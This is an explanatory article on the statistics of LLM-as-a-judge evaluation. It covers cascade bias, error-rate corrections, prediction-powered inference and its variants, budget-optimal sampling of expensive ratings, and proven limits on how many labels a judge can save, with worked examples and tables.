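### Why a cascade's average is biased

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. A cascade keeps the first stage's verdicts on 700 of the answers and sends the other 300 to a fallback that makes no mistakes. Among the kept verdicts, the first stage passes 28 wrong answers and fails 7 right ones, so the cascade reports a success rate of 72.1% instead of 70%. Judging 100,000 answers instead of 1,000 would cut the random error to a tenth, but the average would still be about 2.1 points too high.

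The bias persists because the fallback never sees the kept items. To remove it, the pipeline must give every item some chance of an expensive rating. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, average the following score over all items:

*G* + (*H* − *G*) × *ξ*/*π*

Here *G* is the cheap score, *H* is the expensive score, *π* is the item's chance of an expensive rating, and *ξ* is 1 if the item gets one and 0 otherwise. Suppose the cheap evaluator passes a wrong answer, so *G* is 1 and *H* is 0, and *π* is 0.1. The item counts as 1 nine times in ten and as 1 − 1/0.1 = −9 one time in ten, so its average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, which is the correct score. A cascade sets *π* to 1 when the cheap evaluator's confidence is below a threshold and to 0 when it is above, so no weighting can correct the errors above the threshold.

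Removing the bias adds random error. Suppose the cascade above sends each kept item to the fallback with a 5% chance, so each error it finds there counts 20 times. With 1,000 answers, the standard error of the average (the typical size of its random error) rises from 1.4 points to 3.0. The biased average is still closer to the truth, with a typical total error of 2.5 points. With 10,000 answers, the typical total error is 2.1 points for the biased average and 0.9 for the corrected one.

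*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for platforms that rank models by human votes. If the chance of collecting votes on a pair of models shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can improve at the usual rate, where four times as much data halves the error. Adding a judge removes this limit only if the judge reproduces every human vote. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) keeps every item's chance of selection above zero by mixing some uniform sampling into a rule that selects uncertain items more often.

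The correction removes bias only relative to the expensive evaluator. If that evaluator is a language model, its own bias stays in the average.

### Correcting a judge with known error rates

An older correction uses the judge's error rates. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the model's true success rate is *θ*, the judge accepts a share

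*p* = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve this equation for the true rate, as Rogan and Gladen did for medical screening tests in 1978:

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 80% of a model's answers. The share of answers that are actually right is then (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%. Out of 100 answers, about 83 are right, and the judge accepts 75 of those and 5 of the 17 wrong ones.

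The same judge would give a score of 60% to a model that is right half the time and 87% to one that is right 95% of the time, shrinking the 45-point gap between them to 27 points. Its two kinds of error cancel only when the true rate is 75%. The judge's score is too high for models below that rate and too low for models above it.

In practice, the developer has to estimate the error rates from labelled answers, and could average those labels instead. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction is more precise than this average only when both are above about 85%. At 85%, it helps only when the true rate is close to 50%. On Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes on chat answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat the labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the benchmark AlpacaEval, even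 GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

The correction is attractive mainly because the labelled answers can have a different success rate from the answers being evaluated. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues varied the success rate in the labelled set from 25% to 75%, while the rate they were trying to estimate stayed at 50%. Of the methods compared, only their correction remained unbiased. But the simulated judge had the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets, and a real judge may not if the two sets of answers come from different models.

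*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly shared error rates can fail. Two judges graded answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The table shows the estimates of this lead, in percentage points. The last row uses prediction-powered inference, which the next part explains.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
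|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The correction made the wrong result worse, and its 95% intervals lay entirely below zero. For Mistral Large, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. The correction divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. With separate error rates for each model, the interval for Mistral Large ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overstated the lead, and one of its two intervals did not contain the true value.

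### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs labels for the model under test, but it doesn't assume that the judge's error rates carry over from other models. It adds the judge's average score to the average error on a random labelled sample:

estimate = mean of *G* over all items + mean of (*H* − *G*) over labelled items

Suppose the judge from the earlier example accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 200, it accepts 152 answers and people accept 159. The judge is 3.5 points too strict on this sample, and adding that to 80% gives an estimate of 83.5%. The human labels alone would give 79.5%. But the judge accepted only 76% of the sample, compared with 80% of all the answers, which suggests that the sample contained a larger share of wrong answers than the full set.

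The judge's errors also add noise. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge's scores a weight *λ*:

estimate = mean label + *λ* × (judge's mean over all items − judge's mean over labelled items)

Setting *λ* to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The developer picks the *λ* that minimises the estimated variance, so with enough data the estimate is at least as precise as one from the labels alone. For this judge the best *λ* is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 81.5%.

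The next table compares the methods for this judge, using their variance formulas with 200 random labels and 10,000 cheap verdicts. The last column gives the number of labels needed to reach the same precision without a judge.

| Method | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | about 90 |
| Labels alone | 200 |
| PPI | about 205 |
| PPI++ | about 290 |

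The correction does worst because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's accuracy, although they also contain direct information about the model's success rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which PPI-style estimates have strictly lower variance than such corrections.

### How often to buy an expensive rating

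PPI takes the number of expensive ratings as given. Angelopoulos and colleagues work out how many to buy. Suppose a cheap rating costs *c*, an expensive one costs *C*, and each of *T* items gets an expensive rating with the same chance *π*. Let *V* be the variance of the expensive scores and *M* the cheap scores' mean squared error, which is the average of (*H* − *G*)². The variance of the estimate is then

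(*V* − *M* + *M*/*π*) / *T*

A budget *B* covers *T* = *B* / (*c* + *πC*) items, so the variance becomes

(*c* + *πC*) × (*V* − *M* + *M*/*π*) / *B*

When the two brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on *π*. One, *πC*(*V* − *M*), rises with *π* because more expensive ratings leave money for fewer items. The other, *cM*/*π*, falls because fewer errors go unchecked. The product of these two terms is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

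*π* = √( (*c*/*C*) × *M* / (*V* − *M*) )

Suppose a model's true success rate is 70%, so *V* is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The cheap judge gives the wrong pass-or-fail verdict on 10% of answers, so *M* is 0.10, and an expensive rating costs 100 times as much as a cheap one. The best rate is √(0.01 × 0.10 / 0.11), or about 9.5%.

To get a standard error of 2 points from expensive ratings alone, a developer needs 525 of them. With the mix, the developer needs 276 expensive ratings and about 2,900 cheap ones, which cost as much as 29 expensive ratings. The mix therefore costs as much as 305 expensive ratings, or 58% of the cost of using expensive ratings alone.

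The exact rate matters little in this example, since the cost would still be about 60% of the original budget at a rate of 5% or 20%. A wider price gap doesn't help much either. If the expensive rating cost 277 times as much as the cheap one, as with GPT-6 Astra and JEV, the best rate would be 5.7% and the cost would fall to 54%. Even with a free judge, the cost could not fall below *M*/*V*, or 48%, unless the developer also weighted the judge's scores as in PPI++.

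If the cheap judge is too inaccurate, the rule requires an expensive rating for every item. At a price ratio of 100, this happens when *M* is at least 99% of *V*. Under this rule, a judge that errs on 10% of items is useful for a model with a 70% success rate but not for one with a 95% success rate, where *V* is only 0.0475.

### Buying more ratings where errors are likely

If the cheap judge errs more on some items than on others, a single rate wastes money. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the chance of an expensive rating should rise with the square root of the judge's expected squared error on the item, *u*(*x*). Where the formula gives less than 1, the chance is

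*π*(*x*) = √( (*c*/*C*) × *u*(*x*) / (*V* − *M*) )

The rule uses a square root because an item's cost is proportional to *π*(*x*), while its contribution to the variance is proportional to *u*(*x*)/*π*(*x*). Suppose the judge in the last example has an expected squared error of 0.02 on half of the items and 0.18 on the other half. The rule gives rates of 4.3% and 12.8%, so a ninefold difference in error leads to a threefold difference in spending. The same precision costs 48% of the original budget instead of 58%. Some items may get an expensive rating every time, but none has a rate of zero unless the judge is certain to be right.

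The team tested these rules by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in 1,073 Chatbot Arena comparisons. Each expensive rating was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash. The cheap evaluator was a small Gemma 3 model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts on comparisons between other models. The team also used those other comparisons to set the spending rule. The item-by-item rule reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone required. The estimate was unbiased for Gemini's preferences, which may differ from people's.

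A developer often has no such data at first, and the rule depends on *V*, *M* and *u*(*x*), which describe errors that only expensive ratings can reveal. For this case, the team bought expensive ratings for the first 200 items to set the rule. The improvement was smaller but consistent on both Chatbot Arena and AQA, where people had checked whether answers were correct and supported by a document. But for a success rate near 50%, 200 labels already give a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the mix saves money only when the developer wants more precision than that.

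Adjusting the rate for each item helped little on AQA or on the full Chatbot Arena data, because the cheap evaluators' estimates of their own uncertainty varied little from item to item. It helped more on a subset containing only the comparisons where Gemma was most or least certain. A rule given the actual error on every item often did much better, so most of the possible saving depends on better confidence estimates.

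Poor estimates of the judge's error can also increase the variance. If the judge in the example seems almost certain, with an expected squared error of 0.0001, the rule checks only 0.3% of such items, and any error found among them gets a weight of more than 300. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) offers some protection by adjusting the rates so that the variance is no higher than under either the original rule or uniform sampling.

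With more than two evaluators, the developer also has to choose which ones to use. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calculates the best mix from the evaluators' prices and the correlations among their scores. The result can be a cascade for averages, in which many cheap scores make the estimate of a mid-priced judge's average more precise, and that judge's scores do the same for the estimate of the human average. Each stage corrects the one before it on a shared sample, so the final estimate is unbiased if the developer fixes the weights in advance.

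In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked mathematical proofs and gave a verdict after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning. The shortest reasoning was the most useful on small budgets, and longer reasoning became worthwhile as the budget grew. With more reasoning, the verdicts on individual proofs were closer to the labels, but their average was not generally less biased. The closer match still made the estimate more precise because PPI can subtract that bias.

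### The factor-two limit

How much a judge can save depends on *ρ*, the correlation between its scores and the reference labels. With unlimited cheap verdicts, PPI++ makes each label as useful as

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

labels without a judge. A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.33, 0.7 gives 1.96 and 0.9 gives 5.3. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for pass-or-fail scores and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method can do better.

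They then prove that *ρ*² is at most 0.5 if the judge matches the labels on at least half of the items, but no more often than the model under test is right. The factor is then at most 2, so the judge can save at most half of the labels. These conditions usually hold when a developer tests a new model that may be better than any available judge.

A hypothetical example shows where the limit comes from. A model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and each of three judges matches the reference label on 90 of the 100 answers.

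| Judge | Wrong answers rejected (of 10) | Right answers rejected (of 90) | Reported success rate | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 10 | 80% | 1.8 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 90% | 1.25 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

The strict judge catches every wrong answer, but half of the answers it rejects are right. If the model and the judge both made fewer errors in the same pattern, the factor would approach 2 without reaching it. The balanced judge gives exactly the right success rate, but the developer can't know this without labels. Its verdicts also don't reliably show which answers are wrong. All three judges agree with the labels 90% of the time, so agreement alone doesn't show how many labels a judge can save.

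Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and grades other models against its answers. Model A is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and Model B is right on the same 80 and 15 more. Model A matches the judge on 95 questions and Model B on 85, so the judge ranks Model A first, even though Model A's true score is 85% and Model B's is 95%. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on two-option questions when every model under test is right on every question the judge gets right.

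Real models don't follow this pattern exactly, but the ranking can still be wrong. On MMLU, the team used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key to rank the ten best models of July 2024. Llama answered 79% of the questions correctly, but the resulting ranking was very different from the true one. In the worst case, a judge that agrees with the correct scores on 99% of each model's answers can reverse the order of two models up to 2 points apart.

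The team also measured the correlations on real benchmarks. On MMLU, the largest possible factor stayed below 2, often far below, for every model except the weak Llama 2 7B. It stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 judged the less accurate Llama 3 70B, a case the theorem doesn't cover. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and expert preferences as the labels, the factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. The correlation formula gives a similar factor of 1.96 (*ρ* = 0.7) if two models are evenly matched and a judge agrees with the experts on 85% of pairs, erring equally in both directions.

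Probabilities contain more information than yes-or-no verdicts. When Llama 3.1 405B judged MMLU answers by giving the probability that each was right, the factor rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was more accurate. These models are all old now, so the figures are weak evidence about current judges, but the proof applies to any judge that meets its conditions.

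### What escapes the limit

The theorem doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, because the judge can then be more accurate than the model. An answer key can make judging that much easier. Using Claude Opus 5.5's error rates in the solar-cell study, the correlation formula gives a factor of about 30 when the judge had the key and 1.5 when it saw only the question and the answer.

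A judge can also be more accurate than the model it evaluates, either because that model is weak or because the developer trained the judge for the task. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit for PPI++ rises from 2 to 4. The small Gemma model that cut the cost to 40% in the Chatbot Arena test was trained for its task, but it only had to predict another language model's verdicts, which may be easier than predicting people's.

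Another way around the theorem is to choose which items to label instead of drawing them at random. One method divides the items into groups, for example by difficulty, and applies PPI within each. Dorner and colleagues found that, for new models, this rarely improved on ordinary sampling from the same groups by more than a factor of 2.

The theorem also covers only unbiased methods. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a small bias to reduce random error. Their method estimates a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together. It uses the labelled set to restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range, so that a few unusual labels can't push the estimated rates outside it.

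In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chat replies, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that grouped items by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, which is like having 1.4 times as many labels. The improvement was largest when labels were scarce.

Shen and colleagues also prove that if a developer fixes the judge's error rates at slightly wrong values, more data reduces the random error but doesn't remove the bias. With enough data, an unbiased method is therefore more accurate, as the corrected average was in the cascade example with 10,000 answers. Their own method avoids fixed values by narrowing the range of error rates as labels accumulate. The bias was negligible in their tests, but the proof doesn't cover ranges that depend on the same labels as the estimate.
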